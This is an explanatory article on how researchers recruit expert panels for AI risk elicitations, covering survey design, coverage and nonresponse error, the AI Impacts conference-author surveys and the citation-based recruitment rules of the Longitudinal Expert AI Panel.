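# Recruiting expert panelists for AI risk elicitations

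## What is an AI risk elicitation, and how is its panel formed?

An expert elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting experts' judgments, often as probabilities, about quantities for which data are lacking. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission made the first attempt to standardise the practice in 1975, and analysts have since used it in volcanology, public health and investment banking (Colson and Cooke, 2018, *Expert Elicitation*). The organisers define the questions precisely, test them, train the experts in stating probabilities, and document everyone's answers.

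An AI risk elicitation applies the procedure to harms from artificial intelligence. Researchers might ask how likely it is that an AI-assisted cyberattack will cause more than a set amount of damage by 2030, or that advanced AI will cause human extinction this century. The people who answer are the panelists. Their estimates tend to reach the public as "what experts think", so it matters a good deal who they were and how the researchers found them.

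### Why researchers ask experts about AI risk

The main reason to ask experts is that the other evidence is weak. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), which drew on a workshop with 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and governance, sorts the available data into experiments, historical records and expert judgment. Experiments with AI systems, mostly benchmarks (standardised tests of what a system can do), indicate whether a capability exists but reveal little about how often someone would use it to do harm, or with what result. Incidents are reported selectively, and the records seldom show how much the AI system contributed to an attack. The catastrophes at issue have also never happened, so nobody can check a model of them against past cases the way an actuary can check a flood model against flood records.

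Elicitation fills the gap, but Jackson and colleagues warn against relying on it too heavily, since experts also struggle to give informed judgments when they have no data to start from. In *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, the engineering and policy scholar Granger Morgan similarly argues that elicitation is not a cheap substitute for doing the science, but can help when a decision must be made before the science is ready. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* goes further, describing formal elicitation as one of the few ways left to bring scientific knowledge together when policy cannot wait for conclusive evidence.

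Some questions are still unsuitable for a panel. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, give two examples: the speed of light, which physicists have already measured, and the inclinations of a god, on which there are no measurements. The toxicity of a substance in humans is a good candidate because nobody will run the experiment, but measurements in other species are relevant.

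AI risk questions range between these cases. Whether a given model would help a novice write working malware is rather like the toxicity question, because researchers can reason from trials and benchmarks. The chance of extinction by 2100 depends on how governments, companies and publics behave, and Morgan cautions that people can know a great deal about a subject and still have no skill at predicting outcomes that depend on individual and social behaviour. An elicitation on such a question records what informed people believe, which may not predict what will happen.

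### One-off surveys, Delphi studies and standing panels

The format of a study determines how much participants have to do. In a one-off survey, each person answers once, without seeing anyone else's answers. The large surveys of authors at machine learning conferences work this way. Because taking part requires little effort, researchers can invite thousands of people.

A Delphi study runs in several anonymous rounds. Panelists give estimates and, in many versions, their reasons. A facilitator circulates a summary, and panelists may then revise their answers. In *Use of expert knowledge to anticipate the future*, Bolger and Wright (2016) describe the rounds as continuing until opinions stop changing, but organisers often fix the number in advance. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, which used three rounds and 272 panelists.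 Anonymity makes it harder for a well-known panelist to sway the others, and exchanging reasons clears up disagreements that arise only because panelists read a question differently. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) put the usual length of a three-round study at three to four months, a commitment that busy people can easily refuse or abandon halfway.

A standing forecasting panel, such as the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, keeps the same people for longer and asks them new questions at intervals. Some outcomes become known while the panel is still running, so the organisers can score the answers. They can also track how opinions shift as AI systems change. But panelists may drop out at each new wave, and those who stay may differ from those who leave.

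### From target population to completed answers

Whatever the format, researchers start by defining a target population, meaning all the people whose judgments they want to describe or draw on. They then need a sampling frame, which is the list or rule from which they take names. They draw an invitation list from that frame. Some invitees accept, and some of those who accept finish.

Suppose a survey asks how likely AI is to contribute to a major disaster within ten years. The organisers define their target population as everyone who works professionally on risks from AI. In this example there are 4,000 such people, though real organisers would not know the number.

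| Step | People left | Who drops out here |
|---|---|---|
| Target population | 4,000 | Nobody yet |
| Sampling frame: authors of AI risk papers at recent conferences | 2,000 | Staff of governments, companies and think tanks who do not publish there |
| Invitation list: a random half of the frame | 1,000 | Authors whom the draw passed over |
| Invitations that arrive | 900 | People who changed jobs, or whose spam filter caught the message |
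| Acceptances | 250 | The busy, the uninterested, the distrustful, and people whose employer forbids it |
| Completed answers | 150 | People who began the questionnaire and gave up |

The random draw doesn't systematically bias the result, because the half of the frame it leaves out resembles, on average, the half it picks. But the frame itself can bias the result if it misses part of the target population, a distortion called coverage error. Suppose the authors in the frame would give an average probability of 6%, and the 2,000 people missing from it would give an average of 12%. The whole population would average 9%, but even a perfect survey of the frame would produce 6%, a coverage error of three percentage points. Sending more invitations to the same list would not reduce this error.

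Refusals and dropouts add another error. Suppose that all 1,000 invitees would have averaged 6%, like the frame they were drawn from, but the 150 who finish average 10%. The four-point difference is nonresponse bias. Here the two errors happen to run in opposite directions, so the published figure of 10% is within a point of the population's 9%. The organisers could not tell from the 150 answers whether the errors had offset each other or added up.

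The response rate, the share of invited people who answer, also depends on which group the organisers count, so the figure is ambiguous unless they name the group. Those who finished made up 15% of all invitees, about 17% of those whose invitation arrived, and 60% of those who accepted. The last figure looks much better, but it measures only how many people followed through after accepting.

### Why AI risk experts are hard to find

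AI risk has no equivalent of the licensing register that a researcher can use to find surgeons. It also has no standard degree and no professional body to which most practitioners belong. The people with something useful to say about it work in machine learning, security, biology, law, economics and philosophy, among other fields. Researchers therefore have to decide what counts as expertise before they look for experts, and teams define it differently.

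A good answer often requires several kinds of knowledge at once. For example, to estimate how much a given language model raises the chance that a small group could produce a dangerous pathogen, a panelist would need to know what current AI systems can do outside a demonstration, which steps of the laboratory work beginners fail at, and how to turn partial evidence into a probability. A machine learning researcher may have no laboratory experience. A virologist may have last tried a chatbot two years ago, which is a long time in AI. A skilled forecaster may know neither AI nor virology.

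Bolger and Wright distinguish substantive expertise (knowledge of the subject) from normative expertise, which includes the skill of expressing uncertainty as probabilities. They consider the probability skills fairly easy to teach if experts make time for training, which they often don't. They add that nobody has yet established how much the training improves experts' judgments. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* likewise favours people who know about the quantities being estimated over people trained in probability and statistics. For AI risk, that advice only partly answers whom to recruit, because the substantive knowledge is split between AI and the field in which the harm would occur.

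Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop encountered this split. They regarded experts in fields such as biology or cybersecurity as the most valid source of estimates, but a scarce one. They thought that meaningful estimates also require a sufficient understanding of AI development, and that people with both kinds of knowledge are even scarcer. This is the impression of a small group of practitioners, and nobody has counted how many such experts there are. Jackson and colleagues expect the shortage to ease as working knowledge of AI spreads.

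The workshop also discussed using forecasters as a partial substitute for specialists. Some generalists with a strong forecasting record do as well as specialists on certain estimation tasks, but participants doubted that this would hold for very technical questions, such as how much a model helps with one step of a cyberattack. Saeri and colleagues chose risk specialists over forecasters for a related reason, and accepted that their panelists' probabilities might be less well calibrated as a result.

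Researchers may be unable to recruit experts even when they can identify them. For *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026) sought answers from staff of security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's networks for attacks. Heavy workloads, burnout and confidentiality rules keep such staff from taking part in surveys. The researchers obtained six responses through professional networks and industry contacts.

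Lorenz and Fritz propose simulating panelists to address the shortage. They gave language models expert personas, ran them through Delphi rounds, and found that the estimates agreed with those of three human panels on most quantities. Giarimpampa and colleagues, who used older models and could compare individual answers with those of only six humans, found that the simulated experts' answers clustered around moderate views and matched the real experts' answers poorly. They recommend the method for piloting a questionnaire but not for replacing its respondents. Jackson and colleagues also worry that the method is circular, because the systems producing the estimates are of the same kind as the systems whose risks are being estimated.

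### Two aims of a panel

How much the scarcity matters depends on what the panel is for. Some researchers want to know how opinion is distributed in a profession, such as what share of machine learning researchers put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. They count every member's view equally, however well informed, and need a sample in which each member has a known chance of selection. Other researchers want the best-informed judgments on a question and the range of positions a competent person could defend. They don't need the views of most of the profession, so they choose panelists deliberately.

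Morgan's 2014 paper, *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, treats the choice of experts as a key issue and says that most elicitations select them deliberately. Unlike a political poll, an elicitation usually aims to map the range of responsible expert judgment, so its organisers must include people who represent all the major perspectives in the field. In their own studies, Morgan and colleagues chose experts using their judgment and their reading of the literature, which others must take largely on trust. Experts in Uncertainty's *Introducing structured expert judgement* calls for a well-defined procedure for identifying potential experts and ensuring diverse views. These panels are often small. Bolger and Wright report that, in one common method, adding experts beyond ten or twelve brings diminishing returns, and the recommended minimum is about six.

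Cooke and Goossens take an example from American guidance on earthquake hazards, in which one member of a panel of five is an outlier. An analyst who wants to represent the whole community of experts might give that member's position a weight of 1/100 instead of 1/5, because so few colleagues share it. If the aim is instead to capture the range of defensible views, the analyst needs to record the outlier's position and has no reason to give it less weight because few colleagues agree.

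Cooke's method tests panelists on calibration questions from their field, whose true answers the analysts know or will soon learn, and gives more weight in the combined result to those who do well. Colson and Cooke consider a panelist who states ranges meant to contain the true value nine times in ten. They calculate that if the ranges are sound, the panelist will miss three or more of ten questions about 7% of the time, and five or more only 0.2% of the time. Testing makes recruitment somewhat less critical, because a badly chosen panelist can end up with little influence, but it cannot supply a view that nobody on the panel holds. For AI catastrophe, the calibration questions would have to come from related topics, and people can reasonably dispute their relevance. Where suitable questions do not exist, Cooke and Goossens advise analysts to settle for surveying the views in the community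 or giving each interest group equal seats.

A recruitment method can thus be right for one aim and wrong for the other. Suppose that ten of the 2,000 authors on the invented survey's frame know both AI systems and laboratory biology well. Each has a 50% chance of being invited and then, if they respond like everyone else, a 15% chance of finishing. The organisers can expect fewer than one of the ten on their panel, with a nearly even chance of getting none. This is not a problem if they want to know what the authors think on average, since ten people in 2,000 should hardly move the average. But the same random draw is close to useless for someone who needs the best available judgment on engineered pathogens.

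Suppose instead that the organisers choose panelists deliberately rather than at random. They ask well-placed specialists whom to consult, read the literature to identify the main positions, and choose twelve people, three from each of four schools of thought. This panel may well capture the best arguments in the field. But if the three members of one school put the risk near zero, the resulting "25% of experts" reflects how the organisers allocated the seats, and it would be the same whether that school made up 2% of the field or 60%. An average of the twelve answers has the same problem. Morgan also objects that when experts work from very different models of the science, averaging may produce a distribution that represents nobody's judgment, so it is generally better to show their answers side by side.

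## Whom does a conference author list reach?

Surveying a profession requires a list of its members. Machine learning researchers publish much of their work at a few large annual conferences, so several of the largest surveys of AI researchers have taken their invitees from those conferences' author lists.

### Building the list

Organisers usually choose papers from NeurIPS (the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, formerly abbreviated NIPS) and ICML (the International Conference on Machine Learning). They normally use papers from the year before the survey, so that most of the authors are still working in the field. They then copy the authors' names from every paper.

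Productive researchers appear on several papers, so the organisers have to remove duplicates from the list. Otherwise someone with four papers would get four invitations and a better chance of ending up in the results. This takes care, since two people may share a name and one person may publish under two spellings of their name.

Finding email addresses is slower. A paper may print addresses for only some of its authors, and a doctoral student's university address may stop working after graduation. The organisers search other papers and the web to replace missing or outdated addresses. They then write to everyone they have an address for, or to a random sample of the list.

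*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes how the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, a project of the Berkeley research group AI Impacts, recruited its respondents. The researchers collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. They invited a tenth of this group early, as a pilot, and offered half of the pilot group $50. The half offered payment responded at a substantially higher rate, so the researchers extended the offer to everyone. After several reminders, they had 2,778 responses.

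Of the 20,066 emails, 1,607 bounced or failed, which left 18,459 working addresses. The published response rate of 15% is a share of those working addresses. As a share of all the names on the original list, the rate is just under 13%.

### The author surveys of 2016 to 2023

For the first AI Impacts survey, run in 2016 and reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) defined their population as everyone who had published at NIPS or ICML in 2015. In 2019 a separate team led by Baobao Zhang surveyed people who had published at the same two conferences in 2018. AI Impacts used these conferences again in 2022, drawing on papers from 2021, but wrote to only a random half of the authors because another survey was using the other half. In 2023 it invited all the authors it could find and added four venues: the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI, and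 the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*.

| Survey | Authors on the list | Invited | Answered | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | NIPS and ICML, 2015 | 1,634 | 352 | 21% |
| 2019 | NeurIPS and ICML, 2018 | 2,652 | 524 | 20% |
| 2022 | Random half of NeurIPS and ICML, 2021 | About 4,300 | 738 | 17% |
| 2023 | Six venues, 2022 | 20,066 | 2,778 | 15% of working addresses |

Based on the 738 responses and the 17% response rate, an estimated 4,300 people were invited in 2022. If that was half of the list, the full list had about 8,600 people, roughly five times the number invited from the same two conferences in 2016. The organisers had used much the same rule both times, but the field had grown enormously. A change in the average answer from 2016 to 2022 could therefore mean that researchers had changed their minds, or that newcomers thought differently from earlier researchers.

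Most of the published results also come from fewer people than the totals in the table, because the organisers kept the questionnaire short by giving many of the questions to only a random subset of respondents. The preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the numbers for the questions about extinction. In 2022, the median respondent put a 10% chance on humans losing control of advanced AI, causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. That median is imprecise because only 162 people, under 4% of those invited, answered the question. In 2023, 661 people answered the same question, and the median was again 10%.

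### Does the choice of venues matter?

Adding four venues in 2023 made the results harder to compare with those of 2022, since any shift could have come from the new authors. Of the 3,270 people who opened the questionnaire, 1,895 had published at NeurIPS or ICML and 1,375 had published only at the added venues. Grace and colleagues checked for differences and report that the two groups held similar opinions. For example, their estimates of when AI would be able to do every human job differed by about six years, which is small given that the full sample put the date with a 50% chance 93 years away.

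They also report that the NeurIPS and ICML authors gave answers very similar to those of the full sample. This is weaker evidence than the direct comparison between the two groups, because the NeurIPS and ICML authors made up 58% of the full sample. If the two groups' averages had differed by ten percentage points, the NeurIPS and ICML average would have differed from the overall average by only about four.

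Grace and colleagues called the respondents to their 2016 survey a "representative sample of AI experts", but conceded later in the same paper that NIPS and ICML authors represent machine learning and not AI as a whole. As reassurance, they cited a 2017 survey in which Toby Walsh put an almost identical question to a wider group. Walsh's AI experts gave a median date of 2061 for an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task, and his robotics experts gave 2065, compared with 2057 from the machine learning authors. Grace and colleagues accepted that the groups might still differ on subjects other than timing, which would include risk.

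Geography could matter more than the choice between one machine learning conference and another. In 2016, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task within 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected this to take 74 years. By 2023 the gap had narrowed, but respondents educated in Asia still gave a date 11 years earlier than all other respondents as a group. Switching to venues with a different mix of countries could move the average forecast by years even if nobody changed their mind.

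### What a fixed rule is good for

Anyone with the same papers and enough time can rebuild an author list and check it. The organisers choose the venues and the year, but after that they have little say over whom they invite, so they can't leave out a well-known sceptic or add a dozen colleagues. In a field where people suspect each other's surveys of being rigged, this is an advantage over hand-picked panels.

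The list also has a known length, so organisers can state what share of the people on it answered. They can use public information, such as authors' web pages and citation records, to compare those who answered with those who didn't.

News reports of surveys often leave this information out. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported in November that more than half of the AI researchers questioned in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI (the most advanced systems). In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, about 35% of respondents said that somewhat or much slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Support for a slowdown may well have grown, but differences between the surveys could also explain the gap. The 2023 question offered no option to stop, and it asked about optimism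 rather than what anyone should do. The newer survey may also have reached a different set of people. To separate these explanations, a reader would need the newer survey's exact question, sampling frame, number of invitations and response rate.

### Who is missing from the list

An author list's coverage error depends on the claim it is meant to support. If the claim is about people who published at six named venues in 2022, the 2023 list is close to complete. It is mainly missing authors for whom the organisers had no working address, around 15% of the names. If the claim is about "AI experts", the gap is much larger, and nobody knows its size.

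The size of the error follows from a simple formula:

Coverage error = share missing × (average on the list − average off the list)

The comparison between venues gives organisers of author surveys some evidence of how other machine learning researchers' average answers differ from those of the authors surveyed. Organisers have almost no evidence of this difference for people who don't publish at such venues.

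An author list includes AI company researchers who publish, and 21% of the respondents in 2016 worked in industry. But it leaves out engineers and managers whose work stays inside the company. They may know more than any academic about the company's unreleased systems, or about how carefully it tests them.

Specialists in policy and security are also largely absent, unless they have co-authored a machine learning paper. Many AI researchers who publish in neighbouring fields are missing too. A 2022 survey of authors at computational linguistics conferences had a target population of 6,323. None of those conferences was among the six venues that AI Impacts used a year later, although some of the researchers will have published at both. Newcomers to the field are also missing, because the organisers worked from the previous year's papers. Someone who took up AI research in early 2023, after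 the release of ChatGPT, could not have been on the list for that autumn's survey.

A rough calculation shows how much the missing experts could change the result. In 2023, 38% of respondents put at least a 10% chance on an extremely bad long-run outcome from advanced AI, such as human extinction. Suppose the same share of all listed authors held this view, and that listed authors made up 70% of people with relevant expertise (the 70% is invented). Listed authors with this view would then make up about 27% of all experts. The true figure would be 27% if no unlisted experts shared the view and 57% if all of them did, though neither extreme is likely.

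It is unclear whether surveying only conference authors makes risk estimates too high or too low. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, in which specialists and forecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median was 4.75% among 15 general specialists in existential risk, 3% among AI experts, and 0.38% among 88 superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. The conference authors surveyed in 2023 gave a median of 5% for extremely bad outcomes. On these figures, adding risk specialists to an author survey would barely move the median, while adding many skilled forecasters would lower it. But the two studies asked different questions, and 15 people are too few to establish what risk specialists think.

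### One author, one vote

Author surveys count every respondent equally, so a doctoral student who ran some of the experiments for a single paper has the same weight as the head of the laboratory. A paper with twenty authors also adds twenty times as many names to the list as a paper with one.

Respondents tend to be fairly new to their subject. In 2016 they reported a median career of six years, and in 2023 they had worked in their area of AI for a median of five, according to the preprint by Grace and colleagues. This is acceptable in a study of the profession's opinion, because a profession that has grown so fast is bound to consist largely of newcomers. A study seeking the best-informed judgments might want to give newcomers less weight, or to invite only researchers whose papers were rated most highly.

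Seniority seems to have made little difference to respondents' answers. In both 2016 and 2023, forecasts of when machines would outperform humans at every task showed no significant relation to citation counts or time in the field. In 2023, seniority also had little effect on the probability respondents gave to extremely bad outcomes. These results are somewhat reassuring, but the 2023 comparisons of timing used groups of only 36 to 65 people and could easily have missed a moderate difference.

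### Is a machine learning author an expert on risk?

Critics of these surveys object that writing a machine learning paper does not make someone an expert on risk. A researcher can find a faster way to train image classifiers without having to think about how companies, governments or criminals will behave.

The survey results give this objection a good deal of support. Only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of machines smarter than humans. Grace and colleagues use this figure to argue that the survey did not mainly attract people with an ideological stake in the subject. The figure supports their argument well, but it also means that about nine in ten respondents had not thought a great deal about the subject.

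The wording of a question also changed the answers more than it would have if respondents had held settled, well-grounded views. Respondents who were asked for the year in which machines would have an even chance of outperforming humans at every task put it 17 years away. Others were asked for probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. The forecast for machines being able to do every occupation was about 70 years later than the forecast for every task, though the two events are nearly the same.

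One reply is that the surveys measure what a profession believes, which is worth knowing whether or not the beliefs are accurate. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* makes this argument about a survey by a team at University College London, which asked more than 4,000 AI researchers what worried them most about AI. The team sees the value of the answers in what they reveal about the perceptions of the people who are closest to the technology and have the most influence over its direction, "not in their predictive power." If half of a profession thinks its own work carries a serious risk, a government deciding how to regulate that profession would want to know.

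The reply works for a survey that asks people about their worries, but less well when the organisers ask for the probability of extinction and readers treat the median as an estimate of the danger. Grace and colleagues say that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and that the answers are not a reliable guide to the truth, but they also consider AI researchers among the people best placed to make an educated guess. That seems fair for questions about what AI systems will soon be able to do, but is harder to defend for questions about extinction.

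Choosing respondents for their knowledge of risk would probably change the estimates. In the 2023 survey, participants who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. Thinking about the subject may give people good reasons to worry, or worried people may be more likely to think about it. An author survey can't separate these explanations, and neither can a panel restricted to people with a record of work on AI risk.

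## How do publication and citation thresholds choose experts?

In an author survey, everyone who has published a paper counts as an expert. Organisers who want better-known or better-informed panelists can instead invite only people whose publication or citation counts exceed a threshold (citations are references to their work in later papers). Public databases hold these counts, so the threshold is easy to apply and outsiders can check the result. But organisers still have to decide which papers to count, over what period, and how to compare young researchers with older ones, and each decision changes who qualifies.

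### Whom LEAP is for

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a good example because its organisers have published their rules in detail. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make and evaluate forecasts, launched the panel in June 2025 and sends panelists five or six questions on AI about once a month. By its November 2025 report, 339 experts had completed at least one survey.

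Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) say in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that they want the prominent experts whom policymakers and other leaders would be most inclined to consult. Such a panel can't measure the opinion of a whole profession, and its members aren't necessarily the people who know most about a given danger. But governments tend to hear from prominent people, so it's useful to record their views in a form that someone can later score.

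The panel's early questions dealt with AI progress, scientific discovery and adoption. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about major risks. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports that the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and the median member of the public 35%. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10% if it progresses rapidly.

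To find the experts, the organisers drew on four communities:

| Community | Main ways of finding people | Initial frame | After later additions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer scientists | Citation rankings; review scores of conference papers | 454 | 719 |
| Economists | Citation rankings; members of an existing panel of economists | 391 | 773 |
| Industry | Contributors to leading AI models; technical staff of well-funded companies | 561 | 1,640 |
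| Policy | Research staff of think tanks | 367 | 881 |

They also invited people whom *TIME* magazine had named among the most influential in AI, and placed them in whichever of the four communities they fitted. Invitees could recommend others.

Murphy and colleagues describe the initial frame of 1,773 people as their target population, and later weight the answers to resemble it. The frame therefore has no coverage error, because it includes the whole target population. If "experts" means everyone with relevant knowledge, however, the coverage error could be large.

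### Total citations and citations per year

To recruit computer scientists, the organisers began with OpenAlex, an open database of scholarly work. They selected papers published since 2012 with at least one of 42 topic labels, and dropped those with fewer than 30 citations. They then added up what was left for each author. The 200 authors with the highest totals became the first pool.

A ranking by total citations favours people who have published for a long time, since a paper from 2013 has had a decade longer to collect citations than one from 2023. The 2012 starting date limits this advantage by excluding earlier papers, so a pioneer whose main papers appeared in the 1990s gets no credit for them.

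The organisers therefore made a second pool for people earlier in their careers. They used the date of an author's first publication as a stand-in for age, and counted anyone who had started within the past 12 years as early- or mid-career. After removing those already in the top 200, they ranked the rest by citations per year and took the first 100. In this ranking, each paper's score is

citations ÷ age of the paper in years, where any age below 0.5 counts as 0.5

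and an author's score is the sum over their papers. A ten-year-old paper with 2,000 citations scores 200. A four-month-old paper with 300 citations scores 600, three times as much, although other researchers have cited it far less often.

Without the half-year minimum, the newer paper would score 900, and a paper that reached 300 citations in its first month would score 3,600. The minimum lowers the most extreme scores but still leaves new papers with a big advantage, which they can lose quickly. If nobody cited the four-month-old paper again, its score would fall to 300 at one year and 200 at 18 months. Whether its author made the list could depend on the month the organisers ran the search.

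Citations per year partly measure how fashionable a topic is, because a paper collects citations fastest when many other people are writing about the same thing, as they have been about large language models. This tilt towards busy areas may help with questions about what AI systems will soon be able to do, because the people working in those areas know the newest systems. It's harder to see why it would help with questions about how institutions respond to a disaster.

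Under the 30-citation minimum, someone with twenty papers cited 29 times each scores zero despite having 580 citations in total, while someone with a single paper cited 30 times gets onto the list, though far from the top. The rule filters out many minor papers, but it also disadvantages people who publish steadily on subjects that few others study.

Both rankings favor members of large teams. The published procedure totals citations by author and includes no step for dividing them among co-authors, so a paper with 100 authors and 20,000 citations would apparently add 20,000 to each author's total. A few famous papers also seem to matter a lot. Across the two pools, where data were available, the median computer scientist had 137,732 citations and an h-index of 55, meaning 55 papers with at least 55 citations each. A researcher can reach that h-index with as few as 3,025 citations. The other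 130,000 or so probably come mostly from a handful of very highly cited papers.

The organisers needed more respondents, so they enlarged the two pools to 250 and 200 people and added 75 senior authors. They also invited 80 professors, eight from each of the ten highest-ranked universities for AI.

### Scoring new conference papers

Even citations per year come too late for some people. A doctoral student whose first important paper appeared last month may have no citations at all. To reach younger researchers, LEAP's organisers turned to the scores that reviewers give to papers submitted to the NeurIPS and ICLR conferences. Each reviewer rates the paper and also states how confident they are in the rating. The organisers combined these numbers as follows:

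score = sum over reviewers of (rating × confidence) ÷ (number of reviewers)^0.9

Suppose three reviewers each give a paper a rating of 8 with a confidence of 4. Each review contributes 8 × 4 = 32, so the sum is 96. Dividing by 3^0.9, or about 2.69, gives a score of about 35.7. If a fourth reviewer gives the same marks, the sum rises to 128, the divisor to about 3.48, and the score to about 36.8.

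If the exponent were 1, the score would be a plain average, and both papers would score 32. An exponent of 0 would produce a sum, so the fourth review would raise the score by a third. The chosen exponent of 0.9 produces nearly an average, with a bonus of about 3% for the fourth review, presumably because four people agreeing is slightly better evidence than three. But conferences don't assign a fourth reviewer because a paper is good, and among papers with nearly equal scores a 3% bonus could decide who gets an invitation.

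Multiplying by confidence matters more. A paper that three reviewers rate 10 with a confidence of only 3 scores about 33.5, less than the paper whose reviewers were more confident but gave lower ratings. Reviewers are likely to be least confident about work that crosses fields or tries something unfamiliar. Some AI risk research is like that, so the formula may disadvantage its authors.

The organisers took 40 authors from the latest conferences, ICLR 2025 and NeurIPS 2024, then 20 from the year before, and 10 from each earlier conference back to 2021. They normally chose a paper's first author, who in machine learning has usually done most of the work, and tried the next author if they couldn't find contact details.

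The publication criteria did not cover the NeurIPS track for datasets and benchmarks. This omission is odd for a panel that forecasts AI capabilities, since benchmarks supply much of the evidence about those capabilities. People who build benchmarks could still qualify through another paper or a citation ranking.

### Large fields and loose topic labels

Citation counts also depend on how many people work in a field and how often they cite each other. Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields*, studied 106,622 papers from 13 leading conferences and found that computer vision, the study of how machines interpret images, had the strongest academic impact of the five subfields they compared. LEAP's search ranked computer vision researchers together with those from the rest of AI, so a vision researcher could outrank an equally accomplished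 colleague in a smaller subfield.

The gap between disciplines is far wider. LEAP's organisers also ranked economists by citations per year, using a database of economics papers. The median economist they found this way had 2,441 citations, less than a fiftieth of the median computer scientist's total. A single threshold for both groups would have excluded nearly all the economists or let in undistinguished computer scientists. Separate rankings avoid this problem, but organisers must then decide how many places to give each discipline.

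The topic labels determine whose citations count, and some of LEAP's 42 labels have little to do with risks from AI. They include machine learning for mineral prospecting, earthquake warning and solar radiation forecasting. None of the 42 is for AI safety or AI governance. The closest are probably the labels for adversarial robustness (how well a system withstands inputs designed to fool it) and explainable AI.

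The mineral prospectors probably do little harm, because few people in such a small specialty could collect enough citations to reach the top 200. People whose main work lies outside the 42 labels are a bigger concern. A scholar of AI governance or biosecurity might have thousands of citations, but the search would count only citations to papers with a matching label.

In climate research, too, a search by topic can miss experts' work. To compare scientists with contrarians, one team searched for papers on climate change and chose the 386 researchers with the most citations for those papers. The team acknowledges in its *Addendum* that an accomplished scientist in a neighbouring field such as meteorology could have many publications that the search did not count.

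OpenAlex also gets many labels wrong. *Academic collaboration on large language model studies increases overall* (2024) reports that OpenAlex's software, which chooses among 4,516 topics, ranks the correct one first only 53% of the time on average and in its top three 73% of the time. LEAP's organisers accepted a paper if any of its three labels matched, so they missed fewer AI papers but also let in some with only a slight connection to AI.

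### When several people share one record

A citation ranking depends on the database matching each paper to the right authors, which is hard when thousands of researchers share a name. The software may merge several people into one record or split one person's work among several records.

A citation ranking can select the wrong experts if its database merges or splits researchers' records. Suppose the cut-off is 100,000 citations, and two researchers with the same name have 70,000 and 60,000. If the database merges their records, the combined total of 130,000 qualifies, and the organisers invite one of them by mistake. Someone else loses a place, because the list has a fixed length. If the database splits the record of a third researcher, who has 120,000 citations, into records of 80,000 and 40,000, that researcher is wrongly left off the list. Organisers may notice a merged record when they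 look up the person's email address, but they are much less likely to notice that someone is missing.

Merging the records of researchers who share a name can also misclassify them by career stage, because the combined record starts with the earliest publication by either person. A researcher four years out of their doctorate could be given the starting date of a namesake who began publishing in 1995, classed as senior, and left out of the early-career pool.

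In *What It Costs to Trust a Source*, Porter (2026) compared OpenAlex's author records with those kept by 30 research institutions, most of them universities. The institutions' records confirmed 50.4% of the publications that OpenAlex attributed to their researchers. Some of the rest were genuine papers that the institutions had not yet recorded. Porter works for Digital Science, the company behind Dimensions, a rival database that did better in the comparison, with 69.6%.

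One of Porter's side results is more worrying for anyone who ranks authors, because the inflated records were also some of the longest. OpenAlex credited researchers whose names were hard to tell apart from a co-author's with 647 works each, compared with 91 for everyone else, and the institutions confirmed a smaller share of these works, 36.4%. A random sample of authors would seldom include such a record, but they are more common at the top of a ranking.

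These errors affect some names more than others. *Bridging the Language Gap in Scholarly Data I* (2026), which is about Chinese names, describes a "Wang" who ranked as the most prolific author in science, with 11 papers a day, because hundreds of people shared the record. A ranking could include a few of these merged records under common Chinese names while missing real researchers whose work the database had split up. If opinions on AI differ by region, as the author surveys found for forecasts of timing, such errors could also shift a panel's average.

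### Reaching people who don't publish

Engineers whose employers keep their work private may have no citations. Even among the industry experts who joined LEAP, Murphy and colleagues could find citation data for only 59%, compared with 95% of the computer scientists.

The organisers therefore recruited industry staff without a citation threshold. They ranked the companies behind the leading AI models twice, once by the computing power used in training and once by scores on a public leaderboard. From each ranking, they sought ten core contributors at each of the top five companies and six at each of the next ten, or 220 people in total. This method works only if a company names its contributors, and the organisers found 209.

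They also planned to choose 550 technical staff at random from the 30 AI companies that had raised the most money, but found only 370. Their contact database, Crunchbase, had no details for three of the top ten companies, where they wanted 25 people each, or for seven of the other twenty, where they wanted 15 each. Those ten companies account for all 180 missing people. Inviting more staff from the 20 companies it covered could not make up for this if staff at the missing ten had different attitudes to safety.

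Random selection brings in people whom no ranking would find, but it doesn't test what they know. The companies included makers of data software, driverless cars and military systems as well as language models. An engineer at any of them may know their own product well but have given little thought to catastrophic risk. People with inside knowledge may not be free to use it. Several LEAP panelists skip questions because they hold insider information, so the panel can lose the best-informed answers even after recruiting the right people.

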